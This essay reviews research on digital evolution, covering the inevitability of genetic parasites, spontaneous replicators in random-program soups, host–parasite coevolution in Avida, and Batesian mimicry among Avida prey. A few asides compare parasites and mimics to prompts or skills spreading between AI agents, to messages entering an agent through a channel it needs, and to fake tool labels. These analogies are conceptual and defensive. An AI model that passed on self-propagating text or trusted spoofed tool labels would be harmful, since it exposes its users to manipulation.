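Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argue that we should expect parasites to emerge and persist in nearly any population of replicators, including those built on other rules. They wanted to explain why almost all cellular organisms carry viruses or other genetic parasites.

Their imaginary replicator contains code for the machinery that copies it and a signal by which the machinery recognises what to copy. If a mutant keeps the signal but loses some of the code, the machinery still copies it, and does so faster because it is shorter. RNA molecules shrank in this way in test-tube experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues. Viroids, which are small RNAs that infect plants and encode no proteins, are close to the extreme case of a parasite that consists only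 of the signal.

A replicator would be safe from parasites if the signal were identical to the whole copying code, since any deletion would make the mutant unrecognisable. Koonin and colleagues argue that this state cannot last, because recognising the whole code takes more resources than recognising part of it and brings no added benefit while there are no parasites. Replicators that check less of the code therefore take over, and parasites can then exploit them. The same reasoning applies to defences that evolve later.

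The paper includes a small mathematical model. Let R be the number of replicators and P the number of parasites. The parasite is shorter by a factor of q and therefore copies q times as fast. The strength of the defence is *e*, its cost to the host depends on α, and F is the share of resources still free. If both types decay at the same rate *m*, their growth rates are:

Replicators: R²F / (1 + α*e*) − *m*R

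Parasites: qPRF / (1 + *e*) − *m*P

Suppose that replicators have reached a steady number when the first parasites arrive. Their growth is then zero, so RF equals *m*(1 + α*e*). Putting this into the second expression shows that parasites decline only if

(1 + *e*) / (1 + α*e*) > q.

Without a defence, *e* is zero and the left side is 1, so any parasite that copies faster than its host can invade. If the parasite copies twice as fast and α is 0.1, a defence stronger than 1.25 keeps it out. A defence of about that strength slows the replicators' copying by about 11 per cent. If α is 0.5 or more, no defence is strong enough. Once the parasites have gone, an undefended mutant copies faster than the defended replicators and spreads, so parasites can invade again. Run 2 in Stringmol went through much the same sequence.

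The argument assumes imperfect copying, limited resources, faster copying of shorter replicators, and a drawback to every defence. Most importantly, it assumes that a replicator can lose part of its copying code and still get copied. Stringmol was designed to allow this, since binding sites and copying code can occupy different parts of a string, so its parasites illustrate the argument more than they test it. The assumption may hold even more strongly for text that passes between AI agents, because a prompt or skill does none of the copying itself and only has to contain whatever leads an agent to pass it on.

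In a review published with the article, Erik van Nimwegen accepted the evolutionary reasoning but thought it could not have covered every conceivable replicator. He suggested that a population might remain stable with some members perfectly defended, while parasites lived off mutants whose defences had failed. He also considered the paper's appeals to thermodynamics wrong, because replicators constantly use energy and evolution need not minimise that use. Koonin and colleagues replied that they did not claim a mathematical proof. They defended the physics but replaced "thermodynamic instability" with "evolutionary instability" in several places. The paper's argument about costs and mutants does not depend on thermodynamics.

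In other models, parasites disappear. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* simulated genes inside primitive cells, where a cell with too many parasitic genes reproduces poorly. Parasites made up a quarter of all gene copies at the start and replicated 50 per cent faster than useful genes, yet they had practically vanished after about 16 generations. A large advantage in copying speed is therefore not enough for parasites to persist when replicators live in groups that compete with one another. Because the test added parasites at the start, it provides little evidence about whether new ones keep arising.

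In a well-mixed population, whether hosts and parasites can coexist for long depends on the parasite. Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues (2018), in *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts*, analysed models starting with the simplest case, a parasite one small mutation away from its host, and summarised their conclusion as "you must differ to coevolve". The 2017 argument is therefore strongest on how parasites originate. Their later fate depends on space, grouping and the details of the parasite.

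### Replicators from random code

People wrote the first replicators in Tierra and Stringmol. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started without one. Their main system, BFF, is a "soup" of random strings that can run as programs in a variant of Brainfuck, a programming language with only a handful of instructions. In the standard version, each string is 64 bytes long. The system repeatedly picks two strings at random, joins them end to end, runs the result as one program, and separates the halves again. Programs read and write on the same tape that holds their code, so running a program can change its code.

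No instruction reproduces a program, but any program that happened to copy itself over its partner became two copies, and its descendants could fill the soup. The researchers detected such takeovers by compressing the soup, since many copies of one program compress much smaller than random bytes. Ashford and colleagues see a close parallel with Barricelli's self-copying patterns, which also arose from local rules.

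Replicators did not appear in every language. SUBLEQ has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or negative. Self-replicating programs are possible in SUBLEQ, but the researchers never saw one arise. According to Hickinbotham, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Maximizing the Adjacent Possible in Automata Chemistries*, replicators emerged spontaneously in Amoeba, an earlier system by Pargellis, when the number of instruction types was small. SUBLEQ has the smallest number possible, so a small instruction set cannot be enough on its own. SUBLEQ's reliance on numerical addresses, which Ray had avoided in Tierra, may be part of the reason no replicators arose.

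Some systems can carry out any computation but cannot support replicators. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved this in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* by constructing one. In their system, moving computing elements mark the cells they visit, and an element stops when it enters a cell marked by another. Each element can compute inside its own territory, but information cannot pass between territories, which makes non-trivial self-replication impossible. A designer can therefore prevent replicators, and with them parasites, by isolating programs completely, but this also prevents any useful exchange between programs.

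### What interaction adds

In July 2026, a Google team that included two of the original researchers tested whether programs in BFF discover replication by interacting, and found that they do not. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that finds single replicators, including those that die out before they spread. The detector runs a program next to random bytes, then runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and so on for five rounds. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survive.

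They then compared BFF with a process that just generates random programs and tests each one.

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interactions in BFF | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
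| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can place the reading and writing positions one program length apart, as an exact copy requires. The fastest mixtures depended on such human choices, and when all bytes were equally likely, random generation was slower than BFF. Gradual mutation gave a similar result. When each byte had a 1 in 200 chance of changing per round, the best mixture needed about 1.9 million tested programs, while equal proportions needed 950 million.

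The team also limited how far BFF could build longer code by joining pieces it had copied earlier. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits, but they no longer took over the soup. Random change is therefore enough to produce a replicator in BFF, but the replicator spreads only if programs act on one another. Parasites also need this interaction, because a program that runs alone has no host.

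### Takeovers in a soup with tasks

Replicators continue to evolve after the first takeover. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled grids with 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a 1970s microprocessor. Each program usually interacted with a neighbour. The researchers also divided the population into 32 niches, each with its own mathematical formula to compute. A program that computed its formula correctly had a 100 per cent chance of interacting, minus a deduction for running time, while one that failed had a 30 per cent chance. Fitness is therefore partly built in, because the score affects a program's chance of interacting but the program must still copy itself.

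The first successful replicators copied two bytes at a time with a long chain of paired instructions, which took up all 32 bytes. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could solve tasks, and the number of solved tasks fell. Replicators based on LDIR, an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later displaced them. The LDIR replicators needed only a few bytes for copying and tolerated mutations better. The remaining bytes could hold code for the task, and the number of solved tasks recovered and grew.

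LDIR replicators also took over without tasks, but more slowly. When the researchers removed LDIR and its close relatives from the language, programs evolved a copying loop from another instruction. These programs took over consistently only when there were tasks, and without them the takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

In a minority of runs, programs came to behave differently when the system was testing them. The test placed its input in a part of the processor that always held zero during interactions, a difference the researchers had not intended as a signal. Some programs stopped early when the value there was non-zero, which saved running time in the test, and copied themselves when it was zero.

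### Hosts without a census of parasites

A program that copies itself over its partner gains at the partner's expense, which is exploitation in the broad sense. But the program uses its own copying code, so it is not a parasite. The early Z80 replicators did a lot of damage to task-solving programs this way, without borrowing anything from them.

Parasitism also depends on the direction of copying. A Stringmol replicator copies its partner, so a string that has lost its copying code can still multiply. In the soups, the typical replicator copies itself over its partner, so a program without copying code usually gets overwritten. Losing that code is the easiest way to become a parasite in Stringmol, but it rarely works in the soups.

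Parasites may also be able to arise another way in the Z80 soup. Execution begins with the first program of a pair, and if that program does nothing, execution can continue into the second program's copying code. If that code copies the first half of the shared memory over the second half, it would copy the idle program and overwrite itself. This would be much like parasitism in Tierra, since the idle program would be copied by code it does not have.

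Neither of the 2026 studies measured how often this happens. The detector that Knierim and colleagues used would miss such a program, because it pairs each candidate with random bytes and a parasite needs a working host. Cicala and colleagues tracked the types of replicator and the tasks that programs solved. The soups are good evidence that potential hosts can arise without a designed ancestor, but they do not show that parasites follow. Running Stepney and Hickinbotham's two-way test on pairs of programs from a soup, before and after a takeover, would test this directly.

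## Avida: parasites built in by the experimenter and the arms race that follows

In Tierra, Stringmol and Barricelli's worlds, parasites appeared without anyone writing them. In Avida, researchers wrote the first parasite and released it among the hosts, so the system offers no evidence on whether parasites arise unaided. Its advantage is that researchers can run host populations with and without parasites, remove the parasites halfway through, or stop them from evolving, and measure how the hosts change.

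### Why Avida needed an added parasite

Adami, Ofria and Brown created Avida in 1993 at the California Institute of Technology, according to Fortuna and colleagues. Each organism has its own simulated processor and memory and occupies one cell of a shared world. Its offspring goes into a nearby cell, or a random one in the parasite experiments, and replaces any organism already there.

An Avida organism runs only the code in its own memory, so it cannot use a neighbour's copying code the way Tierra's parasites did. If it loses its own copying code, it leaves no offspring.

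The logical operations that Avida rewards are called tasks, and the standard set has nine. The language has one logic instruction, NAND, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise returns 1. An organism has to combine NANDs to perform most other tasks. NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, needs one NAND, AND needs two, and OR needs three. The hardest task, EQU, returns 1 when its two inputs are equal. It needs five NANDs, and the shortest program that performs it has nearly 20 instructions that must all work together.

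Organisms in Avida usually earn extra processor time for performing tasks. In the parasite experiments, performing any of the nine tasks instead gave a host a resource it needed to reproduce, and hard tasks gave no more of it than easy ones.

### Infection by task matching

*Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity* (Zaman, Devangam and Ofria, 2011) introduced a parasite that has copying code but no processor time of its own. It runs inside a host as a second thread. After copying itself, it tries to inject the copy into a randomly chosen cell. The infection succeeds if the cell contains an uninfected host that performs at least one of the same tasks as the parasite.

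The parasite then takes a set share of the host's processor time, usually 80 per cent. The ancestral host needed about 63 updates to reproduce, where an update is the time it takes organisms to execute an average of 30 instructions each. With only a fifth of its processor time, it would need about 315. This harms the host much more directly than Tierra's first parasites did. When the researchers set the share to 100 per cent, infected hosts could not reproduce at all, and the two populations rose and fell like predators and prey. At 50 per cent, both populations stabilised.

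The table shows how the matching rule works for four hosts and three parasites.

| | Parasite performs NOT | Parasite performs NOT and NAND | Parasite performs AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host performs NOT | infected | infected | resistant |
| Host performs NAND | resistant | infected | resistant |
| Host performs NOT and AND | infected | infected | infected |
| Host performs AND | resistant | resistant | infected |

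Suppose all hosts perform NOT and the first parasite spreads among them. A mutant host that adds AND but keeps NOT gains no protection, and it also becomes vulnerable to parasites that perform AND. A mutant that replaces NOT with NAND escapes. If a parasite then adds NAND to NOT, it can infect both the old hosts and the new ones, so a host can't escape by going back to NOT. A host that switches to AND escapes again, but it has to perform a more complex task.

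Zaman and colleagues compare this arrangement to lambda, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli* by attaching to proteins on the cell's surface. The bacterium needs such proteins to take in food, but it can change them, and the virus can evolve to attach to the changed version.

The designers deliberately left hosts no way to resist infection except by changing tasks, which made those changes easier to study. Each organism could have only two threads, so a host could have blocked infection by starting a second thread of its own. The researchers withheld the instructions for doing this. Zaman's 2014 dissertation, *Host-Symbiont Coevolution in Digital and Microbial Systems*, describes a further setting that gives parasites separate regions of memory. Without it, a host might keep a parasite out by using the region that the parasite was trying to enter. Much like an Avida host, an AI agent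 that has to read incoming messages to do its work is exposed through a channel it needs, but its developers can filter the messages without changing the work.

### Parasites and host diversity

The 2011 study compared 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, each over 200,000 updates. It classified hosts by which of the nine tasks they performed and measured diversity with the Shannon index:

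H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the population in type i. The index is zero when all hosts are of one type, and it rises with the number of types and with how evenly hosts are spread among them. After the researchers excluded runs in which the parasites died out, the index was 1.78 higher for host populations with parasites than for those without. That difference is equivalent to having about six times as many equally common types.

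Mutation creates new types even without parasites, so the researchers repeated the runs with mutation switched off after 100,000 updates. The parasites still raised host diversity, by 1.15. The researchers then compared each of these runs with its counterpart in which mutation had continued. Continued mutation added 0.65 more diversity in populations with parasites than in populations without them. Parasites therefore preserved existing types and made new ones more likely to last.

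A probable reason is that parasites do best when they can infect the most common type of host. That type then declines, and rarer types gain. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, because a type's success falls as it becomes more common. Zaman and colleagues also mention the possibility that resistant hosts reproduce more slowly and so have an advantage only while parasites are plentiful. They did not distinguish between the two explanations.

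The result agrees with Ray's experiment in Tierra, in which a community kept more types of host when he added a parasite, and it comes from many more runs. But the effect of parasites depends on how many resources the environment offers. Acosta and Zaman (2022), in *Ecological Opportunity and Necessity*, divided the same total supply among one, four, ten or 20 resources, each available through different tasks. Parasites raised diversity when there was one resource and made no difference when there were four. With ten or 20, hosts were already diverse without parasites, and adding parasites made them less so.

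### The 2014 experiment on complexity

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, asked whether parasites also make hosts more complex. They ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without for 500,000 updates, in a world with room for 14,400 hosts. Each population began with a single host that performed only NOT. After 2,000 updates in the runs with parasites, the researchers added 400 parasites that also performed only NOT.

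They defined a host's complexity as the minimum number of NANDs needed for the hardest task it performed, and averaged this over the population. Complexity rose faster and much further with parasites. Hosts that could perform EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of those without. In an earlier experiment by Lenski and colleagues, EQU had evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but those organisms also received rewards for the eight simpler tasks, with larger rewards for harder tasks. In the 2014 experiment, harder tasks earned nothing extra, but parasites had an effect similar to that of a graded reward.

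Complexity also rose a little without parasites. The first host performed one of the two simplest tasks, and a mutant that performed no task could not reproduce. Random changes could therefore lead to harder tasks but not to simpler ones. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould compared this kind of process to a drunkard who leaves a pub and eventually stumbles to the kerb because the pub wall stops him from going the other way.

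Several further treatments tested whether the parasites had to be present and evolving.

| Treatment | Host complexity |
|---|---|
| Parasites removed after 250,000 updates | Well below the runs that kept them, but above the runs that never had them |
| Parasite types and their proportions frozen as they were at 250,000 updates | Between the runs with coevolving parasites and those with none |
| Parasite types changed over time as in an earlier run, whatever the hosts did | Also between the two |
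| Hosts and parasites started with EQU instead of NOT | Fell at first, then levelled off above the runs without parasites |

The frozen parasites show that varied enemies are enough to produce some extra complexity even if they do not evolve. Zaman and colleagues conclude that the rest requires coevolution. The replayed parasites are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because hosts eliminated them in 30 runs, compared with 12 in the original experiment, so many of these hosts spent part of the run without parasites. That absence may partly explain the hosts' lower complexity, although the parasites probably died out because they could not respond.

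### Parasites that keep a record of earlier hosts

Hosts don't need to become more complex to escape parasites. The first new task they evolved was nearly always NAND, which is as simple as NOT, and in principle they could have switched between the two forever. A harder task also offers no better protection, because a parasite that performs only EQU can infect an EQU host just as a NOT parasite infects a NOT host. Zaman and colleagues therefore reject an arms race as a sufficient explanation of the hosts' growing complexity. They use the term for escalation in one direction, as when cheetahs and gazelles both evolve to run faster. The process in Avida is still an arms race in the broader sense of successive counter-improvements.

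The researchers attribute this to parasites keeping a genetic record of earlier hosts. A parasite that adds a new task without losing its old ones can infect both current hosts and any that return to an earlier task. Parasites often performed four or five tasks, while most hosts performed only one. Hosts therefore had to evolve to perform tasks that few parasites could, and as the simple ones ran out, the remaining tasks were usually harder. The researchers also calculated, for each task, the proportion of parasites that would fail to infect a host performing only that task. As the runs continued, the safest tasks shifted from simple to complex.

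To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the populations with one host and one parasite at a time. They picked a host mutant that resisted the current parasite, then a parasite mutant that could infect this host, and repeated the cycle for 50 rounds. Each parasite had only one host to infect, so it gained nothing from keeping old tasks. Host complexity ended up no higher than in the runs without parasites, as the explanation predicts.

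However, the test changed the parasites' record and also gave hosts far less opportunity to accumulate mutations that might later contribute to a difficult task. Hosts in the main experiment had 500,000 updates, or roughly 8,000 generations at the ancestor's speed, while a lineage in the test passed through only 50 selected mutants. The low complexity is consistent with the proposed mechanism, but the shorter history could explain some of it. More direct evidence for the mechanism is that parasites retained old tasks while hosts did not.

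### Hosts that can switch tasks in one step

Hosts that evolved with parasites could also switch tasks more easily through mutation. The researchers took the most common host genome at the end of each run and tested every possible change to a single instruction. Mutations that replaced one task with another, while leaving the total number of tasks the same, were more than ten times as common in these hosts as in hosts that evolved without parasites.

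These mutations are valuable because the slower routes are dangerous. A host that gains a new task before losing the old one is temporarily exposed to both kinds of parasite, and one that loses its only task first cannot reproduce. Selection cannot favour a mutation before it happens, but lineages that can escape in a single step are more likely to survive. Zaman and colleagues call the result greater evolvability, where evolvability is the capacity to produce useful variation.

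They checked whether the difference arose simply because coevolved hosts performed harder tasks. In pairs of hosts that performed exactly the same tasks, the coevolved ones still had more switching mutations, though the numbers were lower in both groups. Another possibility is that a host still carries most of the code for a task it recently gave up, so a single mutation can restore it. In that case, the greater evolvability would be a by-product of frequent switching, whether or not selection also favoured it.

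Changing environments can have a similar effect to parasites. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019), in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, exposed Avida organisms to environments that changed in cycles, which kept populations in regions of the space of possible genomes where useful shifts in behaviour were more likely. Canino-Koning (2017) had found in a dissertation that benign changing environments performed best on measures of task discovery and exploration. Evolvability therefore seems to depend on repeated changes in what succeeds, and parasites are one source of such changes.

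### How much follows from the matching rule

Much of the rise in complexity follows from how the experimenters set up the tasks. Hosts must perform at least one of nine tasks, and parasites put hosts that perform the common ones at a disadvantage. The tasks need 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 NANDs, so hosts spread evenly among them would have an average complexity of about 2.8, compared with 1 for the ancestor. Anything that spread hosts across the tasks would therefore raise the average.

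The runs that began with EQU support this reading. Hosts in those runs first escaped parasites by switching to simpler tasks, and average complexity fell to around 3 before levelling off at about the same level as in the runs that began with NOT. Parasites in Avida push hosts towards tasks that few parasites can perform, which increases complexity when the population starts with the simplest task and reduces it when the population starts with the hardest.

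The matching rule also favours the record-keeping that the explanation requires. Each additional task lets a parasite infect more hosts but exposes a host to more parasites, so one would expect generalist parasites and specialist hosts. Zaman's dissertation lists six infection rules available in Avida, and some should lead to different results. One requires host and parasite to perform exactly the same tasks. A parasite that kept an old task would be unable to infect hosts that had dropped it, so no individual parasite could keep a record of earlier hosts. Another rule requires a parasite to perform all of its host's tasks and at least one more. Hosts would then gain protection by adding tasks, and complexity might increase through accumulation instead of switching. Repeating the 2014 experiment under these rules would show how much its result depends on the rule the researchers chose.

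The rule did not guarantee all of these results. Hosts still had to discover working programs for difficult tasks, and 33 of the 50 populations with parasites never evolved EQU. Parasites also had to keep up with their hosts, and in the 12 runs where they died out, they nearly always did so after hosts had evolved EQU or XOR, a task that needs four NANDs. The experiment therefore supports the claim that parasites can drive hosts towards complexity if several tasks are equally rewarding, hosts run out of simple ones to switch to, and parasites remain able to attack hosts that return to the simple tasks.

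### Longer ladders of tasks

*Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* (Vostinar, Skocelas and colleagues, 2021), a review that Zaman co-wrote, calls the limit of nine tasks unrealistic. It reports that when Zaman later provided many more tasks and allowed larger populations, host and parasite diversity kept increasing with no sign of an upper bound.

Acosta and Zaman tested how the number of available tasks affects host complexity by supplying four, eight, 12, 16 or 20 tasks, with ten runs for each combination of conditions. They ranked tasks by how often each had evolved in earlier runs, counting the rarest as the most complex. When all tasks provided the same resource, adding harder tasks made no difference to the average complexity of hosts without parasites. With parasites, complexity rose steadily as the number of tasks increased. The available tasks thus limit how complex hosts can become,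 but in that environment hosts become more complex only if something pushes them away from the easier tasks.

The size of the increase is hard to interpret because complexity here is a task's rank. Hosts spread evenly over four tasks would have an average rank of 2.5, and hosts spread evenly over 20 would average 10.5. Spreading over more tasks would therefore produce a steady rise on its own, as it would in the 2014 experiment.

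Having more tasks available also helped hosts escape parasites. Parasites were most numerous at intermediate numbers of tasks and went extinct only in environments with 16 or 20. With few tasks, parasites could always keep up with hosts and limited the host population. Hosts sometimes escaped when there were many tasks, which ended the pressure that had made them complex.

Complexity also evolved without parasites when different tasks provided different resources. Hosts evolved to perform harder tasks because these gave access to resources that other hosts were not using. Hosts with parasites were still more complex however many resources there were, but the gap narrowed as resources became more varied.

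### Support from other systems

*How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (2019) reached a similar result with a much simpler model. Its organisms reproduce if they predict their environment, and parasites push them to become more complex. Complexity sometimes collapsed, which suggests that it keeps growing only if hosts and parasites advance at a similar pace. Stringmol's replicators also evolved more elaborate defences against parasites, and lost some of these defences when parasites became rare. The link between parasites and complexity is therefore not unique to Avida's matching rule, though the increase isn't guaranteed to last in any of these systems.

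Where hosts and parasites can meet may also matter. In the 2011 and 2014 experiments, they could meet anywhere in the world, so a host that escaped one parasite soon met the others. Zaman asked whether complexity would still evolve if different places had different parasites. A host could then escape by settling where no local parasite matched its task, and a simple task might be enough.

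## Mimicry in Avida's predators and prey

Avida's parasites infected hosts that shared at least one task with them, regardless of the hosts' appearance. A later experiment gave Avida organisms visible labels that predators could evolve to read. Where predators came to avoid the label of poisonous prey, harmless prey evolved to display it.

### Cues, signals and two kinds of mimicry

Biologists distinguish cues from signals by how they evolved. A cue is a trait that informs others but evolved for another reason. For example, mosquitoes find people partly by the carbon dioxide in their breath, but breathing did not evolve to attract mosquitoes. A signal evolved because of its effect on others, and it works because their response evolved too. Flower colours are generally signals because they evolved to attract pollinators, which use them to find food, according to *Honesty, reliability, and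 information content of floral signals*. A push is not a signal, as *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* points out, even though it makes another animal move.

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless type copies the warning signal of a harmful one, as hoverflies copy wasps. In Müllerian mimicry, several harmful types converge on one warning signal. *The Origins of Mimicry Rings* (Franks and Noble, 2002) gives the example of bees and wasps, which share black and yellow stripes. After a few bad experiences with either insect, a young bird avoids both, so fewer of each die while it learns.

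As they become more common, Müllerian mimics protect each other better, but Batesian mimics weaken the warning that protects them.

### An experiment with poisonous prey

Predators in Avida evolve from prey. Researchers add an attack instruction to Avida's programming language, and an organism that acquires it by mutation can kill and eat others. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013), prey could defend themselves only by sensing and moving. Predators taken from the middle of a run attacked prey from the end of that run about a third less often than they attacked prey from the start.

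In *From Cues to Signals*, Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014) added poison and labels. Every organism needed 10 units of food to reproduce. Prey gathered food from a grid of 251 by 251 cells, and a predator received 25 per cent of what its victim had gathered. The system made half of all newborn prey poisonous, a quarter safe and a quarter potential mimics, which were also safe to eat. Each class had its own label and a limit of 1,000 living members.

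The language included an instruction that changed a prey's label to that of another class, but it worked only in potential mimics. The basic attack instruction worked on any prey, but if a suitable second instruction followed it, the attack succeeded only against prey with a particular label. Predators therefore needed further mutations to become selective, and potential mimics needed them to disguise themselves.

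Eating poisonous prey reduced a predator's store of food. In an example from Lehmann and colleagues, a predator with 9 units eats one poisonous prey at a poison level of 0.1 and loses a tenth of its store. To reach 10 units, it then has to eat eight young prey that have gathered one unit each, instead of four.

The researchers tested nine poison levels from 0.01 to 1.0, with 30 runs at each. Each run lasted 500,000 updates, or about 4,200 generations. They counted predators as avoiding poisonous prey if at least 800 of those prey were alive at the end of the run. This threshold was arbitrary, but they report that populations ended up clearly above or below it.

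Predators were unlikely to evolve avoidance at poison levels below 0.2, nearly always evolved it above 0.2, and did so in every run at 0.4 and higher. Runs with strong poison also supported more predators. Lehmann and colleagues infer that avoidance would have benefited predators at low poison levels too, but that selection for it was too weak for it to evolve in the time available.

Potential mimics evolved to change their labels in all the populations. At poison levels of 0.1 and 0.2, they showed no clear preference for the poisonous label. At 0.3 and 0.4 they clearly preferred it, and they survived better than safe prey, which could not disguise themselves.

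The best evidence that predators' behaviour caused the mimicry is that potential mimics had the same instruction at every poison level, but the poisonous label became their preferred disguise only where predators avoided it. Displaying that label brings no benefit until predators avoid it, after which any mutation that leads a mimic to display it improves the mimic's chance of survival. Similarly, parasites in Stringmol got past the replicators' check on their code by carrying the one instruction that the check depended on.

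### When trusting the cue stops paying

Mimics make the poisonous label less informative, and if there are enough mimics, a predator would do better to ignore the label. Suppose a predator and its prey have each gathered 4 units of food. The predator gains 1 unit by eating harmless prey and, at a poison level of 0.2, loses 0.8 units by eating poisonous prey.

If three of every ten prey with the poisonous label are mimics, a predator would gain 3 units and lose 5.6 by eating all ten, so it should avoid them. If five are mimics, it would gain 5 units and lose 4, so it should eat them.

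In general, let *g* be the gain from a harmless prey, *l* the loss from a poisonous one, and *m* the share of mimics among prey with the poisonous label. The average result of an attack is

*mg* − (1 − *m*)*l*.

Avoidance pays as long as this is negative, which means that

*m* < *l* / (*g* + *l*).

The calculation is a simple case of an equation in Lynn (2005), *Learning to avoid aposematic prey*, which also covers prey that differ slightly in appearance. The calculation assumes that predators cannot tell mimics from poisonous prey and lose only the meal when they refuse to eat. The table gives the results for predators and prey with 4 units each.

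| Poison level | Loss from one poisonous prey | Break-even share of mimics | Result in Avida |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 29% | Avoidance unlikely; mimics had no clear preference |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 44% | Near the turning point; mimics had no clear preference |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 55% | Avoidance in nearly all runs; mimics preferred the poisonous label |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 62% | Avoidance in all runs; mimics preferred the poisonous label |

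The experiment limited the share of mimics among prey carrying the poisonous label. There were twice as many poisonous newborns as potential mimics, so even if every potential mimic used the disguise, mimics would make up only a third of the newborns that came to carry the label. If predators avoided the label completely, both classes could grow to their limit of 1,000, and the mimics' share could reach one half. It could exceed half only if the number of poisonous prey fell below 1,000.

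In this example, the break-even share passes one half at a poison level of 0.25. Above that level, predators benefit from avoiding the label even if every mimic displays it, provided that poisonous prey are at their limit. This probably explains much of why the cue stayed useful despite the mimics. Lehmann and colleagues say that, at the birth rates they used, mimics did not undermine the cue. Runs with a larger share of mimics would show whether the cue can fail.

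The calculation explains only part of the result. Without mimics, it predicts avoidance at any poison level. When the researchers disabled the disguise, predators evolved avoidance at lower poison levels than before, but still not when the poison was very weak. Weak selection therefore seems to have delayed avoidance as well.

Other food can also make a warning more robust. Honma, Takakura and Nishida (2008), in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, argue that predators with enough alternative prey need not find out whether prey with a warning are harmful. If avoiding an attack gives the predator time to gain 0.3 units elsewhere, the break-even share in the example rises from 44 to 61 per cent at a poison level of 0.2. The effect was probably small in Avida, where an attack takes only a few instructions.

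Strong poison protects mimics because a predator loses only a meal by avoiding a harmless mimic, which is much better than eating the poisonous prey it resembles. For an AI agent that picks tools by their labels, a trusted label is a reason to use a tool, so trusting a false label means using an imitation. The more harm an imitation could do, the smaller the share of imitations needed to make trusting labels a bad choice.

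### Imperfect disguises

Mimics in nature are often poor copies. Lynn models a predator that attacks any prey whose appearance falls on one side of a threshold. When harmful prey are rare, the predator does best with a permissive threshold, attacking some harmful prey to avoid missing good meals. When harmful prey are common, it does better to refuse anything that looks doubtful, which protects even poor mimics.

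Sherratt (2002), in *The evolution of imperfect mimicry*, used a similar model to show that selection for closer resemblance can fade out. If attacking the harmful species hurts a predator badly, or if the mimic is rare or of little value as prey, a better copy brings almost no extra protection.

Lehmann and colleagues tested poor disguises by letting predators see through them 90 per cent of the time. At poison levels of 0.3 and above, the share of potential mimics that displayed the poisonous label was 29 to 41 per cent as large as with perfect disguises. They conclude that even very imperfect mimicry can evolve when the poison is strong enough.

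This evidence is weaker than the main result. Some potential mimics displayed the poisonous label even at low poison levels, where it gave them little or no protection, so the label's presence alone does not show that selection favoured it. However, less reliable disguises were less common.

### Mimicry rings

Poisonous prey in Avida could not change their labels, so they could neither evolve Müllerian mimicry nor evolve away from their mimics. *Batesian mimics influence mimicry ring evolution* (Franks and Noble, 2003) simulated prey species that could all change colour.

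The simple model represented colours as 20 numbers arranged in a circle, and mutations moved a prey's colour by one step. A single predator learned from what it ate and applied the lesson to similar colours. Each species had 100 members, and each run lasted 5,000 generations.

When one species was harmful and the other harmless, the harmless one came to match the harmful one's colour, whatever colours they started with. The predator had learned that the harmless species' usual colour meant food, so mutants with a less familiar colour survived better. The harmless species kept changing until it reached a colour that the predator avoided.

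Two harmful species usually converged only if they began within about four steps of each other. The predator already avoided each species' colour, so a mutant that lost this colour also lost its protection. But when Franks and Noble added a harmless species, it approached one of the harmful ones and drove that species around the circle until it was close to the other. The two harmful species then converged, whatever their initial colours.

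A group of harmful species that share a warning is called a mimicry ring. In their larger simulation, Franks and Noble gave 20 harmful species two-part colours and ran the system 20 times, for 200,000 generations each. Five or six rings usually formed, and never fewer than four. In *Modelling the Evolution of Warning Signals and Mimicry with Individual-Based Simulations*, Franks (2005) explains that rings stay separate because a mutant with an intermediate colour belongs to neither ring and has no protection.

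Adding four harmless species reduced the most common number of rings to four. Adding more did not reduce it further. When Franks and Noble put an excess of mimics into the simple model, the harmful species almost never converged. In the simulations in *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*, Batesian mimics also destabilized rings, sometimes until the rings collapsed completely. The stable cue in Avida is therefore not a general result.

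Mimicry may also evolve too easily in these models. Franks and Noble ask why Batesian mimicry is not more common in nature when it appeared so readily in their simulations. It may have appeared so readily because their prey could change colour without penalty, and small mutations could eventually take any species to any colour.

### What the experimenters supplied

Lehmann and colleagues supplied the labels, the attacks that depended on them, and the instruction for changing them. They also guaranteed that poisonous prey displayed an honest label. Only the predators' use of the labels and the mimics' choice of which one to display evolved. The experiment therefore shows that once organisms can change their appearance, predators' reliance on a cue can be enough to make deceptive use of that cue common. It provides no evidence on how organisms first acquire that ability.

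Under this division, the poisonous label was a cue because the system assigned it and it could not evolve. Mimics evolved to use a false label because of its effect on predators, which made that label a signal.

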